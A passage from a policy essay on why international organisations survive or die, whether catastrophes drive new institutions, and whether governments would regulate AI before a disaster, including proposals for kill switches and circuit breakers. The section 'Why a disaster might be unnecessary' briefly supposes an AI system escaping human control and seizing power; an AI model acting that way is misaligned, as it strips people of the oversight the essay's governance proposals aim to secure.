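But governments may give large staffs to the organisations they value most, in which case a large staff is partly a sign of support. The data could also exaggerate the effect of staff size. Exact staff numbers were missing mainly for organisations that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra recorded an organisation as small if the books describing it gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some failed organisations may have been larger than recorded.

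### The end of the League

The League had 58 members at its peak in 1934 and 1935. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports that only 23 were left when it closed. This is almost certainly too low, since Mumby (2022) reports that 35 governments sent delegates to the last Assembly. Mumby treats those 35 as the whole membership, but UN Geneva counts 46 members at the time, and the Library of Congress' *Transfer of the League of Nations to the United Nations* counts 43 at the end of the war. The figure of 23 may refer to founding members that stayed to the end.

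According to Dijkstra and Debre, the League's officials were unable to save it. Its secretary-general, Joseph Avenol, spent the day Germany annexed Austria in 1938 planting trees on the lawn of the League's headquarters. After Avenol resigned in 1940, his deputy, Sean Lester, stayed in Geneva with a much smaller staff, while other officials worked from Princeton, Montreal, London and Washington. When League officials went to the San Francisco conference in 1945, they had no seats at first.

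The governments that founded the UN could have tried to reform the League instead, but the Soviet Union resented its expulsion in 1939, and the US Senate had already refused once to approve American membership. The last Assembly met from 8 to 18 April 1946 and dissolved the League. The UN took over its buildings, library and archives, and about 200 of its officials.

In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) examined 26 major international organisations that had ended. They found that 21 had passed on their functions, structure, staff or property to other bodies, nine of them fully and twelve in part. The five exceptions included the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, for which there was little demand after the Soviet bloc collapsed.

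The founders of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) kept their distance from the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome because Fascist Italy had sponsored it, and they set up the FAO in Washington. But the FAO inherited the institute's library, and in 1951 it moved to Rome, although two-thirds of its staff refused to go.

So governments often go on cooperating after an organisation has ended, but a successor may come too late to help. The League had stopped providing any security by the late 1930s, before the Second World War began, and the UN did not exist until 1945, the year the war ended.

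### When members leave

Governments announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022, and in 40% of cases the country later came back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that these withdrawals did not generally make an organisation more likely to cease to exist. The departure of several members at once made no clear difference either, although their earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, had found that it raised the risk.

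A founding member's departure was more dangerous, raising the hazard of death about fivefold. That estimate probably rests on very few cases, because only about 7% of the deaths in the data, or around ten, followed any withdrawal.

More surprisingly, organisations seemed less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the shock may lead to reform, or that the remaining members may find it easier to agree. But their data contain only 100 such departures, and their main model covers deaths one year later. About 0.7% of organisations die in an ordinary year, so one would expect fewer than one death after 100 departures even if the departures had no effect. Their estimate is so extreme that probably none occurred. They report mostly similar results over longer periods, but the evidence that losing a powerful member helps is still weak.

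### Surviving without working

An organisation can survive but do very little. The political scientist Julia Gray calls such organisations "zombies", and distinguishes them from those that function and those that have died. Dijkstra and Debre cite her finding that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning.

It can be hard to tell a zombie from a dead organisation. The quarrel between Algeria and Morocco has hampered the Arab Maghreb Union, which five North African states founded in 1989. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, citing Gray, says it stopped meeting in 1994 and revived in 2012. But Dijkstra and Debre list it as dead because its main body has not met since 2007, though its secretariat is still open.

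The UN, the IMF and the World Bank date from 1945, and the IAEA from 1957. All four have nearly worldwide membership and thousands of staff, and all are well past their first 30 years, when the risk of dissolution is greatest. Given these data, one would expect them to still exist, so their survival is weak evidence that their founders designed them unusually well.

None of the four is a zombie, but their present work is not always what their founders intended. The IMF was set up to oversee a system of par values that ended more than fifty years ago. The UN never got its standing forces and developed peacekeeping instead. The IAEA inspects much more than its founders agreed to in 1956, and supplies much less nuclear fuel.

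### Withdrawals and unpaid bills in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 his government announced that the country would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from another 66 bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN. Many of those are offices or programmes within the UN, which would not count as separate organisations in the survival studies. The list did not include the UN itself, the IMF, the World Bank or the IAEA.

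The research on withdrawals gives no clear forecast of how a US withdrawal would affect the World Health Organization or UNESCO, because the United States is both a founder and the richest member of each. UNESCO has already survived two US withdrawals, from 1984 to 2003 and from 2018 to 2023.

Money is a more immediate problem for the UN. At the end of 2025 its members owed a record of about $1.6 billion to its regular budget, and the United States owed most of it. In January 2026 the secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the UN could run out of cash by July. He complained that its rules made things worse, because the UN has to credit members with money left over at the end of a budget, even if it went unspent only because some members had never paid.

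In October 2025 UN officials said the organisation would withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers for lack of money. In December the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than for 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed deeper cuts, including almost a fifth of the posts this budget pays for. His UN80 reform programme also suggested merging some agencies and closing the UN's AIDS programme.

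A count of organisations that have ceased to exist would miss all this. If the research on peacekeeping is right, withdrawing that many troops will lead to more deaths in civil wars, while the UN will still be counted as a surviving organisation.

### Does the memory of catastrophe fade?

People sometimes blame these troubles on the deaths of the wartime generation. Anyone who was 18 when the Second World War ended is now about 99. On this view, governments looked after the postwar institutions while their leaders remembered what had happened without them, and have become careless since.

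There is good evidence that people forget disasters in this way. Václav Fanta and two colleagues studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries near the Vltava river in the Czech Republic. For about a generation after each of seven great floods, people built new settlements in safer places. The next generation built closer to the river again. The researchers concluded that the memory of a flood depended on living witnesses.

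Personal experience also seems to affect people more than history they have only read about. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that Americans who had lived through poor stock market returns were less willing to own shares, and that recent returns influenced them more than older ones.

The evidence about international organisations is more mixed. Kieran Devine found in 2019 that Britons who grew up during the Second World War were more favourable to the European Union than those who grew up in the decades after it. But young adults, who had no memory of the war, were also favourable. Pew Research Center surveys have found that in many countries younger people think better of the UN than older people do.

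The timing also fits the theory badly. The American Senate rejected the League in 1920, when memories of the First World War were fresh. Ronald Reagan, who was 34 when the Second World War ended, took the United States out of UNESCO in 1984. A year later Congress, which still included many veterans, voted to withhold part of the American contribution to the UN.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that international organisations were most at risk of ending in their first 30 years and fairly safe after about 50. The older ones may have lasted because they were stronger, but there is no sign that more organisations end as the founding generation dies out, which we would expect if fading memory were the cause. Governments have also usually left for reasons other than forgetting why an organisation existed. In their earlier work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the main reasons were that a country's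 aims had moved away from those of the other members, or that other countries had already left.

Organisations may partly make up for lost memories of war. Nobody needs to remember 1945 for the UN to hold its meetings or the IAEA to send inspectors, because the founders wrote those duties into rules. Memory may matter more when governments have to do something new and difficult, such as paying for a reform or giving inspectors more power.

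## Was catastrophe the cause of the postwar institutions?

The UN, the IMF and the World Bank came out of the deadliest war in history, but that doesn't establish that the war caused them. People usually choose 1945 as their example because institutions followed, and a case chosen for its outcome can't show what produced that outcome.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how studying only successes can mislead. Many scholars believed that controlling trade unions helped poor countries grow. They had studied fast-growing countries, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose governments had all repressed labour. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how much they repressed labour and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the differences in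 growth. Across the developing world they accounted for only 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The scholars had not looked at the many stagnant countries that also repressed labour.

We could make the same mistake about catastrophes. Suppose governments build a major institution after four out of 20 great disasters, and also in four out of 20 similar periods without one. Disasters would then not make institutions more likely. But a historian who studied only the four disasters followed by institutions would find a disaster before every institution.

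A second problem with 1945 is that the war had several effects at once. It frightened people, bankrupted some governments, destroyed others and left the United States richer than ever. Even if the war was necessary for the postwar institutions, we still need to know which of these effects mattered.

### Ikenberry's explanation

The best-known alternative to the idea that governments learned from the war comes from Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000). Ikenberry argues that a great war destroys the old arrangements and gives the winner a "windfall" of power. The winner can then dominate the other states, withdraw and leave them to their quarrels, or set up rules they are willing to live with. Such rules may keep serving the winner's interests for a long time.

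Weaker states have reason to be nervous about such an offer, since the winner might later bully or desert them. So the winner limits itself by joining institutions that give the others a say and make its own behaviour more predictable. In return, the weaker states accept its leadership.

Ikenberry expects this bargain when power is very unequal and when the states involved are democracies. A state that is far ahead can more easily give up some immediate gains, and its weaker partners have more to fear if there is no deal. Democracies can make more believable promises, partly because foreigners can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them.

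If Ikenberry is right, a peaceful change that left one democracy far more powerful than other states should also produce institutions, while a disaster that didn't change the balance of power should produce few. The war still matters in this account because it did much to create the American lead, so Ikenberry mainly disputes how the war had its effect.

### Testing the theory on four settlements

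After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was the leading power, and the victors agreed to hold regular meetings to manage their disputes. A proposal for a general security guarantee failed. Ikenberry blames this mainly on the autocracies, whose promises depended on the ruler. His clearest example is the eccentric foreign policy of Tsar Alexander of Russia. This is plausible, although it was Britain, the victor with the strongest parliament, that soon pulled back from the meetings.

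By Ikenberry's measures, 1919 should have gone much better. The United States was strong, most of the Western victors were democracies, and European leaders wanted an American commitment. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach and blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. He may be right, since a majority of senators voted for the treaty with reservations. But a theory is hard to test if we can blame its clearest failure on one man's character. Democracy also made Wilson's promises less reliable, because he needed two-thirds of the Senate to keep them.

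Ikenberry's theory fits the 1945 settlement best. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the way in creating the Bretton Woods institutions, the UN, NATO and a security pact with Japan. But the theory explains NATO better than the UN. The UN's founders thought Soviet membership essential, though the Soviet Union was not a democracy, and the veto lets the United States block any attempt by the Security Council to restrain it. If Wertheim is right, the planners wanted a universal organisation mainly to reassure American voters, whereas Ikenberry's theory is about reassuring foreign governments.

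The end of the Cold War is the most useful test, because power shifted enormously without a world war. The Soviet bloc collapsed between 1989 and 1991, leaving the United States further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries. The Western alliance survived the loss of its enemy, though many experts had expected it to break up, and Ikenberry gives the institutions much of the credit. He also thinks they helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany inside NATO, by making the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

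Governments also banned chemical weapons in a 1993 treaty with its own inspectors and opened the World Trade Organization in 1995. So a change in power can lead to some of the agreements that people credit to catastrophe. But negotiators had started on both agreements before the Cold War ended, and the United States accepted only some limits on itself. It stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning landmines and never joined the International Criminal Court.

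### What the critics say

Glaser (2019) argues that a powerful state can't effectively bind itself, because it will still use force if enough is at stake. One example is the United States' invasion of Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval. Glaser thinks older theories explain the same history well enough. These theories hold that fear of the Soviet Union kept NATO's members together during the Cold War and that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, admired Ikenberry's book but also doubted that institutions effectively limit a dominant state.

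The political scientist Kyle Lascurettes takes a less friendly view of the founders in *Orders of Exclusion* (2020), arguing that great powers write international rules mainly to weaken or shut out a rival they fear. He also examines leading states that passed up chances to change the rules. Britain had such chances in 1763, after winning the Seven Years' War, and in 1848, but it saw no clear outside threat and left the rules largely alone.

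Reviewers debated the book in Shifrinson, Ashford and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XII-12*. Emma Ashford welcomed the additional cases but pointed out that history offers only about twenty, not many for a theory with so many parts. Lascurettes also studied only periods after major powers had fought a war or one had suddenly collapsed, so he missed reforms made in calmer years. Ikenberry and another reviewer thought the two theories could both be true. This seems right, because a leading state can use the same institution to reassure its friends and shut out its enemy.

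Ikenberry's choice of cases is also narrow. He explains in a footnote that he compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 to learn why leading states relied on institutions more in some than in others. By Geddes's reasoning this is legitimate, since a researcher can use selected cases to explain differences among them. But these cases can't show whether governments need a war to build institutions, because all three settlements followed wars.

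Ikenberry has since qualified the argument. He reviewed it in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and the first Trump administration, and has conceded that his early claims about the order's continuity after 1989 were too strong. In Democracy Journal's *A World of Our Making*, he describes how America came to run an international order as "not entirely deliberate", which makes the founding sound less like a calculated bargain.

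Ikenberry was gloomier in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), a February 2026 interview. He said the order was now more likely to collapse, though he still thought its institutions "very hard to kill". He also said other governments would find it hard to trust the United States after Trump, because they know that voters could elect a similar president. This is a problem for a theory in which democracy makes promises more believable.

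### What did the war supply?

The Second World War helped reformers by creating fear of another war, leaving a dominant state willing to lead, and defeating their main opponents. It also lasted long enough for officials to prepare detailed plans. These four conditions usually occur together, but other episodes had only some of them.

| Episode | Fear of a repeat | One state far ahead | Main opponents out of the way | Plans ready | Result |
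|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1919–20 | Strong | Partly | No, the US Senate could refuse | Yes | A League without the United States |
| UN and Bretton Woods, 1944–45 | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governments founded the UN, the IMF and the World Bank |
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Strong | Yes | No, the Soviet Union could refuse | Yes, but hurried | No agreement |
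| End of the Cold War, 1989–95 | Weak | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Chemical weapons ban and World Trade Organization |

The Baruch Plan failed even though fear was strong in 1946, and governments made substantial agreements after 1989, when fear was weak. The successes differ from the failures mainly in whether anyone with the power to refuse an agreement still wanted to.

In 1945 the Allies were occupying Germany and would soon occupy Japan. The war had also changed minds in the US Senate. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who had opposed American involvement before Pearl Harbor, signed the UN Charter for the United States. An accident or epidemic might change a senator's mind, but it is unlikely to remove a hostile government. Opponents can also change sides without a catastrophe. The chemical company DuPont did so before the 1987 ozone treaty, once it had substitutes to sell.

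It is hard to imagine governments founding the UN in 1945 without the war, so the war was a cause in that sense. Fear probably also helped by making the organisation popular with voters. But the war seems to have contributed at least as much by changing who held power as by teaching anyone a lesson. We can't work out the exact share of each effect from four episodes labelled this roughly.

### Agreements with and without a catastrophe

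A fairer comparison also includes catastrophes that led to little and agreements that governments reached without one.

| | Substantial agreement | Little agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | UN and Bretton Woods institutions, 1944–45 | Influenza pandemic, 1918–20 |
| **No catastrophe** | Antarctic Treaty, 1959; Outer Space Treaty, 1967; Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 |

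The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, probably more than the First World War. The victors negotiated the League's Covenant in Paris while people were still dying of it, and Wilson fell seriously ill there, possibly with influenza. Yet governments made no comparable effort against the disease. Wartime censors had played it down, and doctors didn't know its cause, because nobody isolated the human virus until 1933. When governments revised their main treaty on epidemics in 1926, they added smallpox and typhus but not influenza. An international network to track influenza began only in 1952.

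Many politicians faced the First World War and the influenza pandemic at the same time. They had a theory of what caused wars and a plan to prevent them, but they had neither for influenza.

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, set aside territorial disputes, and let members inspect one another's stations. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlapped. But scientists from all twelve countries had worked together there during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and nobody had found anything on the continent worth fighting over.

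The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. Neither superpower had stationed such weapons in space, so neither had to give any up. The Biological Weapons Convention went further and banned a whole class of weapons. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because the military had little use for them when it had nuclear ones. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing.

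In May 2017, WannaCry, software that locked computer files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House puts the worldwide cost at around $8 billion, including £92 million for Britain's National Health Service. A researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering an internet address. Britain reorganised how it handles such attacks, but hardly any international rules followed, because no institution had the authority to write them.

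These cases show that governments don't always build new institutions after a catastrophe, and that they sometimes build them without one. But we can't use the table to estimate how much a catastrophe improves the odds of new institutions, since anyone can fill its boxes by looking for suitable examples.

Past catastrophes may also have influenced the agreements in the bottom row. All three dealt with military dangers, and the people who negotiated them had lived through the Second World War. The space and biological weapons treaties came after the Cuban missile crisis. But if a disaster can influence governments for 25 years, almost every twentieth-century agreement followed one, and the claim that agreements follow disasters becomes almost impossible to disprove.

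### The 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19

The financial crisis of 2008 is hard to place in the table because the response was large, but governments wrote no treaty. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, first met in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the financial system. Regulators then agreed on Basel III, a set of standards requiring banks to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money so they can absorb larger losses. Each country has to put these standards into its own law, and the United States had not adopted the last part, agreed in 2017, by the end of 2025.

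The speed owed a lot to the Asian financial crisis, after which finance ministers set up the G20 and the forerunner of the Financial Stability Board in 1999. Chatham House also credits experts' understanding of how the panic was spreading and central banks' authority to act. It also cites bank failures that struck all the major economies together. This is an exaggeration, since no large bank failed in Canada, Australia or China, though their exporters suffered too. The poorer countries that the crisis hit had little say in the new rules.

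COVID-19 did far more harm and has so far produced less. Chatham House cites estimates of 19 to 36 million deaths above the number expected in normal years. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and according to WHO they adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It doesn't bind anyone yet because governments can't sign it until they finish an annex.

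Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating companies would set aside a fifth of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic for WHO to distribute, at least half of that free. Governments missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them up to another year, WHO reports.

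Negotiators still disagree about how to exchange pathogens for benefits. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) explains that African governments won't agree to share pathogens unless the benefits are equally firm. They want samples and data to stay in their country or region of origin, and manufacturers to get access only after accepting its terms and signing a contract with WHO. Others argue that manufacturers may be able to get the genetic data anyway. In November the negotiators again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 countries would still have to ratify the agreement.

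SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2002 and 2003. In 2005, WHO's members adopted binding rules that require governments to report any outbreak that might become an international emergency. They had been revising the old rules since 1995, and SARS gave them a reason to finish. COVID-19, a related disease, killed more than 20,000 times as many people as SARS. It has led to some amendments to the 2005 rules, though the United States rejected the amendments, and to an agreement that is not yet open for signature.

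Chatham House blames the poor response to COVID-19 on the dispute over where the virus came from, distrust of experts and WHO's weakness. Governments could also blame one another, which was harder in the 2008 financial crisis. These reasons are convincing, though the Pandemic Agreement also requires much more than the rules adopted after SARS did. Reporting an outbreak costs a government fairly little, but drug companies and the countries that host them stand to lose money under the agreement's annex.

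### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear accidents make a better comparison than wars and epidemics, because the technology and the main international agency stayed much the same from one accident to the next. About 140,000 people fled their homes after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but the United States could fix the failures itself, and no treaty followed. The American nuclear industry founded an institute that inspected its members' plants and compared their performance. In 1982 the IAEA launched a similar service for governments that asked for it, and by early 1985 the agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and sending help.

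After the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, then detected radiation that had drifted more than a thousand kilometres. Diplomats turned the IAEA's guidelines into two conventions, and governments adopted both on 26 September. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was trying to show more openness, which probably also helped.

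The Chernobyl conventions were fairly easy to accept because they cover only warnings and help after an accident, not how anyone should build or run a reactor. Governments didn't agree on a reactor safety treaty until 1994, and it relies mostly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The accident got the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, but governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the 1994 treaty that would have set stricter safety requirements. The United States and Russia, among others, opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration.

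The severity of the accidents can't explain this pattern. Most of the radiation from Fukushima fell on Japan or the Pacific, so other governments had less reason to see themselves as victims. They also had less left to agree on, because the Chernobyl conventions already existed. The three accidents therefore aren't independent tests. The work that followed Three Mile Island had likewise made it easier to respond to Chernobyl.

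### When does a disaster lead to an agreement?

Taken together with the ozone treaty and COVID-19, these accidents suggest that an international agreement is more likely after a disaster or a serious warning when five conditions hold:

1. An existing body has the expertise and standing to bring governments together and draft a text.
2. The cause is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The main governments have compatible political interests.
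5. A workable remedy is available.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Three Mile Island did not meet the third, and COVID-19 did not fully meet the second and fourth. The list also fits the 1918 influenza fairly well, since the disease crossed every border but nobody knew its cause or had a remedy. Chatham House reaches similar conclusions and adds that the harm should fall on all the major powers about equally. It also relies heavily on Chernobyl and COVID-19, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

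The main weakness is the small number of cases. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and a handful of disasters covers only a few of them, so other lists of conditions would fit the cases just as well. The cases are also famous ones that people in AI governance already like to cite. Some of the conditions overlap, since an established agency is often the reason a remedy is available. The fourth condition, that governments' interests were compatible, is partly circular because it is hard to judge without looking at whether they reached an agreement.

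A better test would start with a long list of accidents and near misses and score each one on the five conditions before looking up what governments did. It would also need to include problems that never caused a disaster. In Antarctica, for example, governments had an active scientific network, compatible interests and a workable plan, and they signed a treaty without a disaster prompting them.

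## Would governments agree on rules for AI without a catastrophe?

People who think AI governance needs a catastrophe first often leave open how bad it would have to be. They could mean any of these claims:

1. Governments will agree on serious rules only after a catastrophe on the scale of a world war.
2. They need a serious disaster, but one comparable to Chernobyl or the 2008 financial crisis would do.
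3. They need no disaster, because forecasts, research and minor incidents can persuade them.

The answer also depends on which rules count as serious. A few embarrassing incidents may lead a company to promise to hire an auditor. It would take much more to get the United States and China to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which is closer to what Baruch asked of Stalin in 1946.

Governments agreed on the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chernobyl conventions without a world war, so they clearly don't need one for every kind of international rule. Those agreements took little away from the most powerful countries, and perhaps rules for AI would have to take more. But the Second World War is a poor precedent for such rules. Even after tens of millions of deaths, the great powers did not accept an authority above themselves, and the UN's founders gave them a veto.

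### Why governments might need a disaster

Chatham House makes the best case that governments need some disaster, though not a world war. It sees almost no prospect of a binding agreement between the United States and China under present conditions. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it would gain little from a treaty. China can't accept checks that would let outsiders see its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Each government hopes that advanced AI will give it an advantage no rival can match, and fears what would happen if the other developed it first.

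Private companies also control most of the technology and know the most about it. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. The EU set aside about €1 billion to enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years. Some gap is normal, since no regulator spends as much as the industry it regulates. The more serious problem is that regulators often lack the staff to test the best models themselves, or the legal power to demand information, and have to rely on what developers tell them.

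International institutions cannot make up for this. The UN is short of money and usually seeks consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the least willing government will accept. Governments also disagree about how important AI will be, and so about what would be worth giving up for an agreement.

According to Chatham House, a crisis can help governments agree by forcing quick decisions, concentrating authority in a few people and making it embarrassing to keep blocking a deal. AI failures that froze the world's financial markets could plausibly have this effect, since they would hurt all the major powers in a field where experts already have authority.

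The argument about present obstacles is stronger than the argument from history. Of the three crises that Chatham House studied in detail, only the 2008 financial crisis led to substantial new international rules. By Geddes's reasoning, these cases also can't show that governments need a crisis, because Chatham House did not similarly study agreements that governments reached in calmer times.

No disaster preceded the Kigali Amendment, which governments adopted in 2016 to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A draft led by the United States had been ready for years before enough governments wanted it, and Chatham House mentions the amendment in its recommendations to show why it helps to have a text prepared. UN experts had also developed norms on what states may not do in cyberspace as early as 2015, two years before the WannaCry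 attack that is supposed to have helped clarify them. WannaCry is therefore a weaker example of a disaster leading to rules than it seems.

### What Chatham House wants governments to prepare

Chatham House calls its approach "explicitly second-best", and its advice is about getting ready for the weeks after a crisis.

Most importantly, it recommends that governments draft treaties in advance. They would settle the main duties, the definitions and the general approach to enforcement while nobody is in a hurry, and leave the most contentious questions, such as how to share the costs, until they bring the treaty into force. The draft should come in separate parts, so that negotiators facing an AI-assisted biological attack could use the relevant part without also agreeing on finance. Governments could also agree on "red lines" and on procedures that would begin when someone crossed one.

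Several countries already have public institutes that test AI models. Chatham House proposes giving them a formal role in emergencies and having them organise teams of experts who could help other countries. Governments would also get emergency powers to demand data from companies and temporarily restrict AI systems. To prevent abuse, the law would define in advance what triggers these powers, and courts would supervise their use.

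Companies would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, along with "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, such as the missing step in a plan for a chemical attack. Diplomats would set up private channels like the 1963 hotline. Countries would investigate incidents jointly so that they could agree on the cause, rather than argue about it as they did with COVID-19.

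This is sensible advice, but it partly conflicts with the argument behind it. A government that passes emergency powers or requires shutdown switches is already regulating AI before a crisis. Chatham House partly avoids this problem because drafting a treaty doesn't commit anyone to signing it.

American legislators have already taken up one of these ideas. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also backed a kill switch, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

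### Why a disaster might be unnecessary

One argument that governments would agree on rules without a catastrophe is that AI, unlike most of the dangers people compare it with, could threaten the governments themselves. Chernobyl and the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed people but did not threaten the survival of most governments, so politicians elsewhere could wait for public anger before they acted. An AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, or take power from the people who now hold it. A president who understood this would have the same reason to act early as one who saw an enemy preparing to attack.

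The atomic bomb is the main historical example. Governments took it seriously before anyone had exploded one. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after a letter signed by Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might build such a weapon. After the war, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to get rid of atomic weapons.

But leaders first responded to the threat by building the bomb. They made no serious attempt to control it internationally until after Hiroshima, and that attempt failed. So leaders may well act early when they feel threatened, but still choose to race to build the technology.

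AI could turn out differently from nuclear weapons if leaders changed how they see the danger. In the 1940s a government could protect itself against a rival's bomb by having its own. But if the danger is that nobody can control the most advanced AI, a country gains no protection from building it first. Agreement therefore depends largely on whether leaders fear the technology more than they fear each other, and many now seem to fear both.

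A better nuclear example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases, which the Soviet Union had resisted for decades. No nuclear war or accidental launch had preceded it. But Reagan had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and written in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Nobody can say how much the film influenced him, but a fictional disaster can evidently serve as a vivid warning.

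The treaty isn't a perfect counterexample, because a reactor at Chernobyl had exploded the year before, and Gorbachev later said the accident had made the effects of a nuclear bomb easier to imagine. But talks on these missiles had begun in 1981, and a new Soviet leader who wanted a deal probably mattered more than the accident. Two hostile great powers accepted intrusive inspections without first going through anything like a world war.

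Public pressure can also grow for more ordinary reasons. People who lose their jobs to AI may demand rules even if they have never worried about humans losing control of it.

### Those who don't want to wait

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they called for an international AI agency on the day the UN's first global meeting on the subject opened. The agency would collect evidence, help develop common safety tests, gather reports of incidents and help governments that lack expertise, but it would not license every model.

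They would start with whichever countries are willing, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, and go ahead without the United States or China if necessary, though they expect to need both eventually. In their view, the main conflict is between governments and private companies, and China's rivalry with the West matters less.

Much of this is an argument about what governments should do. Chesterman and Hall say that preventing a disaster is nearly always cheaper than repairing the damage, which is plausible, but governments often put off things that would save them money. The League of Nations is also a discouraging precedent for starting without the leading powers.

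The IAEA is a more encouraging precedent, because its members strengthened it after the discoveries in Iraq. An AI agency that at first did little except collect incident reports could still be valuable later, because it would have staff who understood the problem when governments wanted a treaty. The two sides disagree less on this than they seem to, since Chatham House also wants to build on the network of national AI institutes, although it thinks a formal international organisation will have to wait.

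The California senator Adam Schiff made a similar appeal to Congress in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He urged colleagues to listen to experts' warnings and reminded them that Congress had failed to deal with social media and with foreign interference online. A pessimist could use the same examples, since both problems did visible harm for years and, by Schiff's account, Congress still has not dealt with social media.

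### Why even a disaster might not be enough

Nate Soares and others who share Yudkowsky's pessimism doubt that governments would respond well even to a frightening AI disaster. COVID-19 is their most troubling example, partly because the Pandemic Agreement is unfinished. Some scientists suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Right or wrong, that suspicion was a good reason to scrutinize risky virus experiments, but the US government did not pause funding for the most dangerous ones until May 2025.

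Chatham House adds the example of climate change, where governments have promised far less than the problem requires. Climate change is a weaker test of whether disasters lead to agreements, because the harm builds up over decades and rarely produces a single event that everyone blames on the same cause. Governments also sometimes agree on part of a problem while failing on the rest, as they did with the Kigali Amendment.

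An AI disaster could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. Suppose criminals use a Chinese model and an American company's software to build AI agents that disable hospitals in a dozen countries. Washington and Beijing would blame each other, and private companies would hold most of the records needed to settle the argument. Governments might respond by banning each other's products and spending more on their own.

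Governments sometimes respond to disasters, as they did after Chernobyl and the financial crisis. The previous cases suggest several conditions that make a response more likely, but they also show that a disaster would not reliably lead to an agreement.

### Leicht's argument about American politics

Chatham House thinks a crisis could overcome the current deadlock. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, agrees that governments will mostly react to events, but expects much less of their reactions. Before the events of 2026, he argued that American politics had made it nearly impossible to create broad international institutions for AI in advance.

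Leicht's main reason is that the United States doesn't need other countries' help to regulate AI. If Americans wanted stricter rules, Congress or the states could pass them. American foreign policy has also changed. When the United States backed NATO and the World Trade Organization, it made concessions to allies in return for modest support, but now it prefers one-off deals. A plan led by China would fail as well, because other countries would fear losing access to American chips and models.

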